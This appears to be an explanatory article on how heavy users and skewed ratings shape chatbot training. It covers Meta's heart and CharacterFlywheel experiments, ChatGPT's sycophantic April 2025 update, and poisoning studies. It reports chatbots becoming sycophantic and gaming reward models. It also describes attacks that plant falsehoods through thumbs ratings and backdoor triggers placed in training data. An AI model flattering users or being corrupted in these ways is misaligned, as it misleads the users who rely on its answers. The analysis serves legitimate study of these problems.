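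Each version in the live test answered at least a million prompts, and the team used exactly a million per version in its significance calculation. At a heart rate of 0.1%, the baseline would receive about 1,000 hearts per million prompts. The moderate version's 9.7% gain is then about 97 extra hearts, and the aggressive version's 28% gain is about 280.

Han and colleagues tested whether chance could explain these gains by treating every prompt as an independent trial. For rare events, the variance of a count is then roughly the count itself, and the variance of the difference between two counts is roughly their sum. The z-score is the difference divided by its standard error, and by convention a result is significant if z exceeds 1.96.

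| | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Extra hearts | 97 | 280 |
| Standard error | √(1,000 + 1,097) = 45.8 | √(1,000 + 1,280) = 47.7 |
| z | 2.12 | 5.86 |
| Design effect at which significance disappears | (2.12 / 1.96)² = 1.17 | (5.86 / 1.96)² = 8.9 |

The last row allows for Meta having randomised people rather than prompts. The design effect multiplies the variance, so z is divided by the square root of the design effect. The smaller gain would no longer be statistically significant if the design effect were above about 1.2, nor would the larger gain if it were above about 9. Meta has not published the actual design effect.

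With clicks this rare, the design effect is approximately the average number of hearts per person, weighted by how many each person gave. If person k gave hₖ hearts during the test, that is

Σ hₖ² / Σ hₖ

If nobody gave more than one heart, it equals 1 and the published calculation is right. If one in ten of the people who gave a heart gave two, it is 1.18, which is enough to make the smaller gain insignificant.

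The larger gain is more robust. Suppose that 100 people gave five hearts each and 500 people gave one each, for a total of 1,000. The design effect would be 3, and the gain would remain clearly significant. If the first 500 hearts came instead from 25 people who gave 20 each, the design effect would be 10.5 and the gain would not be significant. Those 25 people would be about 5% of the heart-givers and would have given half the hearts, a concentration close to that of Amazon's film reviews.

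Tests on other products suggest that the problem matters in practice. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, randomly divided Facebook users into groups that received identical treatment, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. When they treated every observation as independent, they found a "significant" difference in two weeks of search data nearly half the time, instead of the expected 5%. That error rate corresponds to a design effect of about 8.

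In *Confidence intervals for AB-test*, Dubarry (2015) ran 500 similar comparisons on a public log of clicks on search advertisements. Intervals that should have contained the true difference 95% of the time did so only 59% of the time, which implies a design effect of nearly 6. When he treated users, rather than individual ad displays, as independent, the intervals contained the true difference almost exactly 95% of the time.

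If hearts behaved like these clicks, the 28% gain would still be significant, though only narrowly at a design effect of 8, and the 9.7% gain would not be. But hearts are much rarer. Users in Dubarry's log clicked on 4.4% of the displays they saw, so many clicked repeatedly, whereas most people in Meta's test probably gave no hearts. That difference would tend to reduce the design effect, unless a few people gave hearts habitually.

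Other evidence for the gains doesn't depend on this calculation. The version with more weight on hearts received more of them, as expected. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that Meta had not trained for hearts, the heart model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts. Both versions therefore probably raised the heart rate, but the size of the increase is uncertain, especially for the moderate version.

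The mismatch is easy to correct. *Towards Optimal Variance Reduction in Online Controlled Experiments* (2021) explains that a test needs a different procedure when the unit it randomises is not the unit it analyses. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018) describes one such procedure, which adds up each person's clicks and messages, then calculates the variance of the ratio from those totals. Microsoft was already using it daily in its own tests.

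Even with the variance corrected, a rate per message gives more weight to people who send more messages. In a simulation by Deng and colleagues, a sixth of the users were heavy, with an average of 30 observations each and a click rate of 80%. The others had far fewer observations and lower click rates. The pooled click rate was 67%, but weighting each user equally gives about 48%. Meta's 28% gain is in hearts per message, so it could reflect a small rise among many users or a large one among people who spend hours in role-play. Distinguishing between the two would require a count of hearts per person.

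### A cap on characters but not on users

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the second system. Starting from Llama 3.1, Meta built 15 versions of a model for AI characters and released the last eight to the public between August 2024 and March 2025. In each round, the team collected conversations with the latest version, paid annotators to compare responses, trained reward models on those comparisons and used the reward models to train the next version. Annotators' preferences were the main source of reward, and users' own reactions had a secondary role.

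The team had far too many conversations to use them all, so it reduced them in three stages. It first removed material that raised privacy or safety concerns. It then grouped prompts by meaning and discarded near-duplicates. Finally, it adjusted the mixture to meet constraints such as taking at least 10% of the examples from the first turn of a conversation and no more than 3% of the conversations from any one character.

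The published list contains no equivalent limit for users. The cap on characters would limit someone who talks to a single character all day, but only once that character reached 3% of the data. In a set of 100,000 conversations, one person could in principle supply all 3,000 allowed for a character. Someone who talks to 20 characters could supply even more.

Removing near-duplicates probably does more to limit heavy users. It would discard many repetitive requests like those for the same time-travel story in WildChat, but it would not limit a heavy user with varied interests. Meta may also have had a per-user limit that it did not publish.

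Other choices could increase heavy users' share. The team aimed to balance short conversations with long ones, partly to retain what it calls power users. It also looked for prompts that the model handled badly, at first by choosing those whose responses had the lowest average reward. Long conversations tended to score lower regardless of quality, so this method over-represented role-play and romance fourfold. People who hold long romantic conversations with AI characters are likely to be heavy users, so the method may have selected for them until the team switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score.

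Conversation histories can also influence the model without any clicks. In one experiment, the team hid all emojis from the reward model so emojis could not affect its scores. The chatbot's average emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because it imitated the style of earlier turns in the conversations it trained on. If heavy users supply a large share of those conversations, their style can spread in the same way, even if they never rate anything.

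*CharacterFlywheel* also offers evidence on how quickly feedback goes out of date. A model trained on prompts from the latest version's users did better in a live test than the same model trained on prompts from earlier versions. Annotators' judgements also went out of date. A reward model trained on comparisons collected up to late September 2024 chose the preferred response 72.5% of the time on that batch, but only 57.2% of the time on October's. Guessing would give 50%.

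After a month, the model was much less accurate on new comparisons. Some of that drop may have come from changes in who the annotators were or which responses they saw, rather than in what people like.

### Breadth and depth

Meta judged each new version by how much people used it. In week-long tests, it typically gave the new model to 10% of users and the current one to another 10%, then compared two measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of days on which a person was active:

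breadth = (1/n) Σᵢ (dᵢ / 7)

where n is the number of people in the group and dᵢ is the number of days on which person i was active. Engagement depth is the average amount of activity, such as messages sent, among people who were active at all:

depth = Σᵢ sᵢ / (number of people with sᵢ > 0)

where sᵢ is person i's total activity for the week. Nobody can add more than 1 to the sum in the breadth formula, so the heaviest user counts for at most seven times as much as someone who was active on one day. Depth has no such ceiling.

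For example, suppose that 900 people send 10 messages each in a week and 100 people send 500 each, for an average of 59. If only the heavy users change, sending 20% more, the average rises by 17%, to 69. If the light users double their messages instead, the average rises less, by 15%. Breadth stays the same in both cases if nobody's active days change.

The table gives the change in both measures for each public version. It also shows how often a reward model preferred the new version's responses to the old one's, on conversations from users and from Meta's internal testing. An asterisk marks statistically significant changes.

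| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, user conversations | Preferred, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
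| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Nie and colleagues report seven successes out of eight, which is true of each measure separately. Only six versions improved on both measures, and only four did so significantly. These significance tests are sounder than those for the heart experiment because the team calculated the variance from each person's weekly total, which accounts for any similarity between one person's messages.

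With version 13, depth rose by 19.4% and breadth by 2.1%, so people were active on few additional days but did much more on the days they came. The rise in depth may have come from thousands of ordinary users each chatting a little longer, or from a small group chatting for many more hours. Publishing the change in the median user's activity alongside the average would have helped tell these explanations apart.

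A week-long test also misses many occasional users. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 people who visit daily and 100 who visit on about half of all days. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them daily visitors. In general, a person who visits on any given day with probability p has a chance of

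1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

of appearing in a test that lasts k days. Over seven days, someone who visits one day in 20 has a 30% chance of appearing, while a daily user is certain to. The bias shrinks slowly, and doubling the length of a test only roughly halves it.

In *CharacterFlywheel*, missing the occasional users inflates average activity in both groups by about the same factor, so the inflation largely cancels out when Meta reports the change as a percentage. But the tests still contain little evidence about how occasional users respond to a new model.

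### Four biases in users' reactions

The team trained smaller models to predict five reactions: a heart, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down, a written comment, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes. It kept the models for thumbs-up and for continuing the conversation. These mostly agreed with the annotator-trained reward model on which version was better. But Nie and colleagues found four biases that made these models unsafe to train against directly.

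One problem with training on user reactions is delayed feedback. People tend to skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the full answer that follows. The question may have made that answer possible, but a model trained on the clicks learns to favor long answers over clarifying questions.

Meta AI's goodbyes result from ending bias. People often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the model learns to associate these pleasantries with approval. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. The bias appeared for both hearts and thumbs and in two products, so it probably isn't specific to one button.

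The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varied widely by activity, such as between romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict many ratings correctly by identifying the activity and ignoring the quality of the response, as in the invented companionship example. Heavy users can make this worse. If a few hundred enthusiasts supply most of the ratings for one kind of role-play and rate it generously, the model will predict similarly high ratings for everyone who tries it.

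The last bias is confounding context. The models' scores depended too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns and too little on the response being scored.

All four concern what a click means, so a per-user cap would correct none of them.

### The twelfth version

Version 12, released in November 2024, was the clearest failure. The reward model rated its responses above the previous version's in 70.7% of user conversations, the highest figure for any version, but in only 43.7% of internal conversations. Users engaged with it less deeply. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led the chatbot to produce responses that the reward model could no longer score reliably.

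Meta's researchers responded with a rule that the reward model should prefer a new version no more than 65% of the time, and ideally about 60%. They report that later versions followed the rule, but their figures include a rate of 68.1% for version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth of any version. A high preference rate alone was therefore a poor warning sign. The gap between the rates for user and internal conversations distinguishes the two versions better, at 27 points for version 12 and 11 for version 14. Any threshold would be a guess, though, because there is only one clear failure to learn from.

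The thumbs-up model's scores would not have revealed the failure either. In a small study, they tended to rise from version 7 through version 12, although version 12 did worse with users. A model of users' clicks can therefore give higher scores to a chatbot that users like less. This doesn't show that thumbs caused the failure, since the main reward came from annotators' preferences.

Because of this failure and the four biases, the team decided not to use the thumbs-up and continuation models as direct rewards in reinforcement learning. It uses them only to help rank candidate training examples. For each prompt, a model writes several responses and the reward models score them. If the best response scores high enough, it becomes an example for the next version to imitate.

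Ranking is safer because the thumbs-up model can only select from responses the chatbot has already written. If none of them contains an unnecessary goodbye, the thumbs-up model can't add one. Meta AI's heart training also picked the best of several responses, but it repeated the process for about 10,000 steps. The chatbot could become slightly more likely to say goodbye at each step, which would put more goodbyes among the candidates at the next. *CharacterFlywheel* builds new ranked examples for each version and keeps annotators' preferences as the main score.

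Neither precaution changes which users' reactions the models are trained on. When annotators rate two candidates almost equally, the click-trained models can determine which one becomes a training example. If heavy raters gave most of the clicks, their preferences will determine the outcome of most of these near-ties.

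## ChatGPT's April 2025 update

Meta's character team decided not to train its chatbot directly on predictions of users' clicks, but in April 2025 OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to an update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic, flattering and agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy and good advice. The company attributed the problem partly to user feedback but did not say that a few heavy raters were responsible.

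### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It gives an example of the model's obvious flattery, in which a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

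The rollback removed only part of the problem. It replaced the April version, which employees called HH, with the late March version, called GG. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained publicly that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The reward OpenAI added in April can therefore explain why the flattery got worse, but not how it began.

### A weakened safeguard

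OpenAI typically tests many small training changes separately, then combines them into one model. The April update changed how the model used feedback, how it remembered earlier conversations and how recent its data were. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI said in its longer account, published on May 2, that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

The thumbs reward was appealing because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but user feedback can also favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

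Changes that pass separate tests can still fail together. Suppose the primary reward scores a candid answer 3 points higher than a flattering one, and two changes to training each shift the total 2 points towards flattery. The candid answer still leads by 1 point with either change alone, but with both, the flattering answer leads by 1 and training pushes the chatbot towards it.

Memory may also have contributed, so some of the sycophancy in April may have been unrelated to users' ratings. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) later tested 14 models and found that placing a matching profile of the user directly before a question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

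It is uncertain how much the thumbs reward contributed to the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams at OpenAI blamed the shift on giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI was more cautious in public, describing user feedback as "likely amplifying" the shift. Training the same update without the thumbs reward and comparing the two models would be the most direct check, but OpenAI has published no such comparison.

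### Good test results and uneasy experts

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations and A/B tests generally looked good. Users in the A/B tests preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries. None of OpenAI's required pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. The A/B tests included thumbs ratings among their measures, so they rewarded some of the same behaviour as the training.

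Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style, but three employees told the reporters that the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI trusted the A/B tests more, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Heavy-user bias could have made the results of those tests look better than they should have. Wang and colleagues showed that people who use a product daily are certain to appear in a short test, while many occasional users may not. The bias can reverse a result if the two groups have different preferences.

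Suppose 1,000 people could receive a new version of a chatbot. Of these, 200 use it every day, and their satisfaction rises by 10 points. The other 800 each have a one-in-ten chance of using it on any given day, and their satisfaction falls by 5 points.

| Length of test | People who appear | Daily users' share of them | Average change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 280 | 71% | +5.7 |
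| 7 days | 617 | 32% | −0.1 |
| 14 days | 817 | 24% | −1.3 |
| 28 days | 958 | 21% | −1.9 |
| No limit | 1,000 | 20% | −2.0 |

A one-day test would show a clear improvement, even though four-fifths of users like the new version less. Recruiting more people wouldn't fix this, because a larger one-day test would have the same mix of users.

Wang and colleagues proposed a correction that uses the speed at which the result changes. If h(k) is the estimate from a test of k days, and the bias shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, a better estimate is

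k × h(k) − (k − 1) × h(k − 1)

To reduce noise, the paper calculates h(k − 1) with each day left out in turn and averages the results. In the example, the seven-day estimate is −0.14 and the six-day estimate is +0.22, so the corrected figure is −2.3, close to the true −2.0. In the paper's simulations of 14-day tests, the correction removed about 90% of the bias when a new feature's effect was stable and about 65% when the effect faded as people got used to the feature.

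The method assumes that the new version doesn't change how often people use the product. That assumption was false for HH, because people came back to it more often.

A longer test also helps only if the company gives each person equal weight. In the example, the 200 daily users make 200 visits a day and the other 800 make about 80, so daily users account for 71% of visits however long the test runs. If everyone rated the same share of answers, daily users would also give about 71% of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says it looks at "aggregate metrics" but does not say whether each person counts equally, and it has not published the length of the April tests.

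Heavy-user bias would have favoured HH only if frequent users liked it more than occasional users did, and nobody outside OpenAI can check whether they did. In its first account, OpenAI gave a different explanation, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy compliments at first and find them grating within days. A short test would miss that change even if every user had the same tastes and gave the same number of ratings.

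### A shared taste or a few enthusiasts

A reward model could learn to favour flattery because most raters like it a little or because a few like it a lot. In the second case, it also matters whether those few rate more often than others. The invented figures below give the same overall approval rate in each situation. Each situation has 1,000 raters and 10,000 ratings of flattering answers, and everyone approves of plain answers half the time.

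| | Everyone likes flattery a little | A minority likes it a lot | A minority likes it a lot and rates more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings per person | 10 | 10 | 55 for 100 people, 5 for 900 |
| Approval of flattering answers | 56% | 80% for 200 people, 50% for 800 | 74% for 100 people, 34% for 900 |
| Approval across all ratings | 56% | 56% | 56% |
| Approval if each person counts once | 56% | 56% | 38% |
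| People who favour flattery | 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

A developer who saw only the pooled 56% would train the same chatbot in all three cases. Counting each person once would reverse the result only in the case where the enthusiasts also rate more. In the case where a minority has strong tastes but rates no more than anyone else, 80% of people have no preference for flattery, even though the ratings are evenly spread.

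To tell these cases apart, OpenAI would need ratings linked to accounts, with names removed if necessary, and a label for whether each answer was flattering. It could then recalculate approval with each account counted once. If the preference for flattery disappeared, heavy raters would be the likely cause.

OpenAI could find out whether tastes differ by testing whether people are consistent. If everyone has the same mild preference, a person's reaction to one flattering answer doesn't help predict their reaction to the next. If 200 of the 1,000 are enthusiasts who rate no more often than others, someone who approved of one flattering answer has a 59% chance of approving of another, instead of 56%. That difference is small, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, which probably gave OpenAI enough data to detect it. OpenAI would also need to compare each person's ratings of flattering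 and plain answers, because some people approve of nearly everything.

To learn the tastes of people who never rate ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI would have to ask a random sample of users about randomly chosen answers and get most of those users to reply.

### Evidence about people's tastes

Studies outside OpenAI suggest that people tend to prefer agreement, but not strongly or everywhere. In three datasets of human comparisons, Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to grade how much each response validated the user. In Anthropic's public data, people preferred the more validating response in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three datasets.

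Preferences also varied with the type of claim. When Chatbot Arena users made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the gap in favour of validation was 23.4 points. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less validating response to such claims.

A preference for agreement doesn't seem to require a few people to supply most of the ratings. Anthropic's data came from only 115 people, but Chatbot Arena's came from tens of thousands of voters and had a gap nearly as large. The comparison is rough because the datasets also differ in their instructions, prompts and responses, and the analysis did not separate people by how many ratings they gave.

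Controlled experiments avoid the problem of who chooses to click feedback buttons. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned paid participants to one of four versions of the same OpenAI model. One version behaved normally, and the others were instructed to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. In one study, 200 people discussed policy questions with their assigned version. In another, 198 people got feedback from it on emails they had written.

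Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the normal one, possibly because the normal one was already agreeable. On a benchmark of users' stated opinions, the normal version agreed with the user 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the accuracy-first version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one.

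These results suggest that many people dislike being contradicted but gain little from additional praise. Yet HH offered additional praise and won its A/B tests. Naveed and Fain had only about 50 people per version in each study, so they could easily have missed a mild preference that a test on ChatGPT's users would detect. A few participants may also have loved the flattery without changing the averages much.

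Some users clearly like sycophancy. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which studied user discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy, found positive feelings about it in roughly 10% of the discussions. One person who wrote as a mental health professional defended the chatbot's affirming approach. People who post about sycophancy are not a random sample, so the 10% is not an estimate for all users.

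Users' ratings of Claude are a further reason to be careful with raw clicks, because people may approve of a harmful conversation until they notice the harm. *Who's in Charge?* reports above-average approval for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs or judgement, and also for those in which users showed signs of having adopted a false belief. Approval was below average when users had acted on Claude's words or judgements in ways that conflicted with their own values, and users expressed regret in many of those conversations.

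The researchers also tested whether a standard Anthropic reward model favoured such responses. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw them out, generated 32 answers to each and used the reward model to select among them. This neither substantially raised nor lowered the rate of problematic answers. Users therefore appeared to rate these conversations more favourably than the reward model did. One possible reason is that people who seek this kind of conversation rate generously, whatever the answer. The thumbs data can't confirm this because they don't show how the same users would have rated a different response.

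A mild preference for flattery shared by many people could explain the April update without any unusual group of raters. No published evidence shows whether ChatGPT's heavy raters like flattery more than other people do.

### Who uses ChatGPT's feedback features

Cooper and Zafiroglu's 2023 survey remains one of the few sources on how people use ChatGPT's feedback features. Of its respondents, 78% were aged 18 to 34 and 63% were men. More than half lived in continental Europe, and 72% used ChatGPT at least weekly. About a fifth worked, or had worked, in AI or data science.

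The survey covered three ways of giving feedback. Users could click thumbs up or thumbs down, write a comment, or ask for a new response and say whether it was better than the original.

| Type of feedback | Respondents who had used it | Of those, used it at least about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 76% | 53% |
| Comparison with a new response | 63% | 47% |
| Written comment | 29% | 26% |

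Because the sample favoured people who give feedback, Cooper and Zafiroglu's figures are more useful for comparing types of feedback than for estimating what share of users give each type. The more effort a type of feedback took, the fewer people gave it, and the less often they gave it. Written comments also came disproportionately from people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT, although the association was weak.

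People who wrote comments mostly wanted to contribute to AI development, describe how well ChatGPT handled their task, or report a fault. Social or ethical concerns were the least common motive listed. People have little to report when a chatbot flatters them without making an obvious mistake.

Users could not revise a rating after submitting it. Someone who enjoyed ChatGPT's praise at first and later found it insincere could give new answers a thumbs-down, but the original thumbs-up would remain. This fits OpenAI's explanation that short-term feedback misled the company.

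The survey also helps explain why testers liked HH but it angered the public. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update. But about 80% of Cooper and Zafiroglu's respondents had not shared feedback about ChatGPT outside the product. Public complaints and thumbs ratings come from overlapping but different groups, and either can be unrepresentative.

### Volunteers as testers

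After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would sometimes add an "alpha" phase, in which users who wanted to give direct feedback could try a model before its release. This adds a layer of self-selection, because volunteers choose whether to take part as well as whether to rate, while people in an A/B test choose only whether to rate. Judging by the survey, the volunteers would probably include many frequent users and people with a background in AI.

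Volunteers could still reduce another bias, which arises when people report only the answers that delighted or annoyed them. OpenAI would need to ask the volunteers about every conversation or a random selection. They could also explain what bothers them, which isn't recorded in a thumbs-down rating.

Whether the added self-selection matters depends on what OpenAI wants to know. To find a fault, it needs only a few people who notice it, and enthusiasts may be better at that than average users. People like those who complained loudly about HH might have joined such a phase and caught the problem. But volunteers are a poor guide to how many users will like a model, however many take part. OpenAI could get a fairer estimate by inviting a random sample of users and reporting how many declined.

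### What the companies have said since

OpenAI has described its changes only in general terms. In its first account, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, states that the company had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. It does not explain whether thumbs ratings still serve as a reward or how much weight they have.

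OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy during training and used the score as a reward signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Such a reward can counteract flattery whether the model learned it from many raters or a few, but it doesn't correct for other preferences that heavy raters might have.

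User preferences continued to shape the product in other ways. GPT-5 included a router that decides which model answers each question. OpenAI trained it partly on how often users preferred each response and when they switched models. OpenAI also still tracked how often people returned. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Counting daily users at least gives a heavy user the same weight on any given day as someone who sends one message.

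OpenAI has also let users choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". This may suit different tastes better than any weighting of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because people who enjoy warmth can have it without changing the default for everyone else.

OpenAI does not train on data from its business products by default, so the feedback it trains on comes mainly from personal accounts. People who use ChatGPT only through an employer's business plan have little influence on that feedback.

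In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's researchers warn that training on short-term approval could reward conversations that weaken users' judgement, and call for rewards that account for longer-term effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta recommend more representative groups of annotators and checks on whether preference data reward agreement with false claims.

None of these documents reports how many ratings each user gave. OpenAI reported GPT-5's sycophancy separately for free and paying users, so it could presumably do the same for people who rate often and people who rarely do.

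## Experiments with a small minority of raters

Without company figures, researchers can build a set of ratings themselves, choose what share of it a minority supplies, and train a model on the set. The minority was an attacker trying to plant a falsehood in one such study, and users who sincerely liked bad advice in another.

### A falsehood planted by votes

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) asked whether a user who can only write prompts and rate responses could change what a model tells other users. Their attacker prompts the model to state a chosen falsehood some of the time, then gives those responses a thumbs-up and the truthful ones a thumbs-down.

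The MIT team worked with two models of 7 billion parameters and mainly reported results for one of them, Zephyr. In the basic experiment, it trained the model on 2,000 rated responses. The attacker's ratings made up 200 of these, and a public data set represented everyone else's feedback. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), changes the chatbot directly, without a reward model. It makes responses with a thumbs-up more likely and responses with a thumbs-down less likely, with a penalty for moving far from the original model.

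One falsehood was that an invented animal existed. On test questions about this claim that offered a true statement and a false one, Zephyr chose the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards. The figure after training was 65% in a variant that tied the attacker's ratings more closely to the question asked later. Zephyr's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so a routine check of its abilities would not have revealed the attack.

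False financial news, such as a sudden fall in the stock market, spread more easily. Zephyr chose the false headline 34% of the time even before the attack, because small models often guess when a financial question is ambiguous. The figure rose to 81% when 200 of 2,000 ratings (10%) were hostile. It was still 73% with 100 hostile ratings and 10,000 ordinary ones, when only about 1% were hostile.

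The researchers assembled the rated examples themselves rather than collecting ratings from live users. They first checked that models would state the falsehood often enough for an attacker to reward it, and found that GPT-5 did so in 43% of attempts and Zephyr in 68%. They didn't model separate accounts, so it is an assumption that one person supplied all the hostile ratings. The assumption is plausible because anyone could click 100 or 200 times.

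### Choosing a falsehood and volunteering one

A model that guesses at random between two options picks the false one half the time. The rise from 5% to 51% therefore shows that Zephyr stopped rejecting the claim, which is a smaller change than coming to prefer it. The 65%, 73% and 81% figures are better evidence of a preference.

The attack had much less effect on answers to open questions. When the researchers simply asked what the invented animal was, or what the stock market was doing, Zephyr answered as it had before the attack. This was true for training sets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, of which 10%, 30% or 40% were hostile, so even 2,000 hostile ratings had no visible effect. In a preliminary run with 5,000 hostile ratings among 10,000, the falsehood appeared in 16% of answers.

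The gap is less puzzling in terms of odds. Raising the probability of the false answer from 5% to 65% multiplies its odds by about 35, which is enough to reverse the result of a two-way choice. But if a model would make the same claim only once in 100,000 open answers, the same increase in odds brings it to about once in 2,900.

Computer code was an exception. The basic mixture of 200 hostile ratings among 2,000 led Zephyr to write programs that skipped a security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that feedback can more easily strengthen a habit the model already has than teach it a new fact. Programmers sometimes skip that check in real code, whereas nobody had written about the animal.

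The training method mattered too. The team repeated the animal experiment with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses in which one is preferred. The false claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. The paper describes these effects as comparable to KTO's, but they are far below the 51% and 65% seen with KTO. A company that trains on pairs may be much less exposed than one that trains on single clicks, although one experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model isn't enough evidence to be sure.

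### Why the count can matter more than the share

If 100 hostile ratings among 10,000 work almost as well as 200 among 2,000, a large number of other raters may not outweigh one hostile person. They do so only when they rate the same thing as that person.

Suppose a model predicts that people will approve of a certain claim with probability p. Each approving rating pushes the prediction up with a force of 1 − p, and each disapproving one pushes it down with a force of p. If h people's clicks approve of the claim and m disapprove, one pass through the data moves the prediction's underlying score by roughly

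η [ h(1 − p) − mp ]

where η is the size of a training step. This is exact only while p stays near its starting value, but the total number of ratings does not appear in it. Ratings of recipes or spreadsheets push the model in other directions, and their effects on this claim are small and mostly cancel. If training continues for long enough, the prediction settles where the two forces balance, at h / (h + m).

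| Ratings approving the claim | Ratings rejecting it | Ratings of other things | Approving share of all ratings | Where the prediction settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 900 | 10% | Near 100% |
| 100 | 0 | 9,900 | 1% | Near 100% |
| 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 1% | 50% |
| 100 | 900 | 9,000 | 1% | 10% |

A crowd ten times larger does not change the attack's effect if its members are rating other things, but 900 people who reject the claim nearly cancel that effect. The number of unopposed ratings still matters, because five of them would give the model only five small updates before training ended.

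Hillel and colleagues explain their result similarly. The hostile ratings all push in the same direction, and ordinary feedback is largely unrelated to that direction.

The best evidence that the number of bad examples can matter more than their share of the data comes from outside user feedback. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents to the training text that were meant to teach the models to produce gibberish after a particular phrase. A hundred such documents failed, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

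The pattern also held in fine-tuning, when a developer further trains a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues trained models to answer harmful requests only when a trigger phrase followed them. Whether the attack succeeded depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Both experiments, which correspond to the first two rows of the table, used phrases that hardly ever appear in ordinary text, so almost nothing in the clean data could counteract what the model learned. Further training on clean text can also weaken the effect, as it slowly did in a separate experiment where a trigger made the model switch from English to German.

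Other work on preference data gives more weight to the share of poisoned examples. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that, in the PoisonBench benchmark, the effect of poisoned preferences grew steadily with the logarithm of their share. But the share and number of poisoned examples rise together unless researchers also vary the amount of clean data. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind had not done that.

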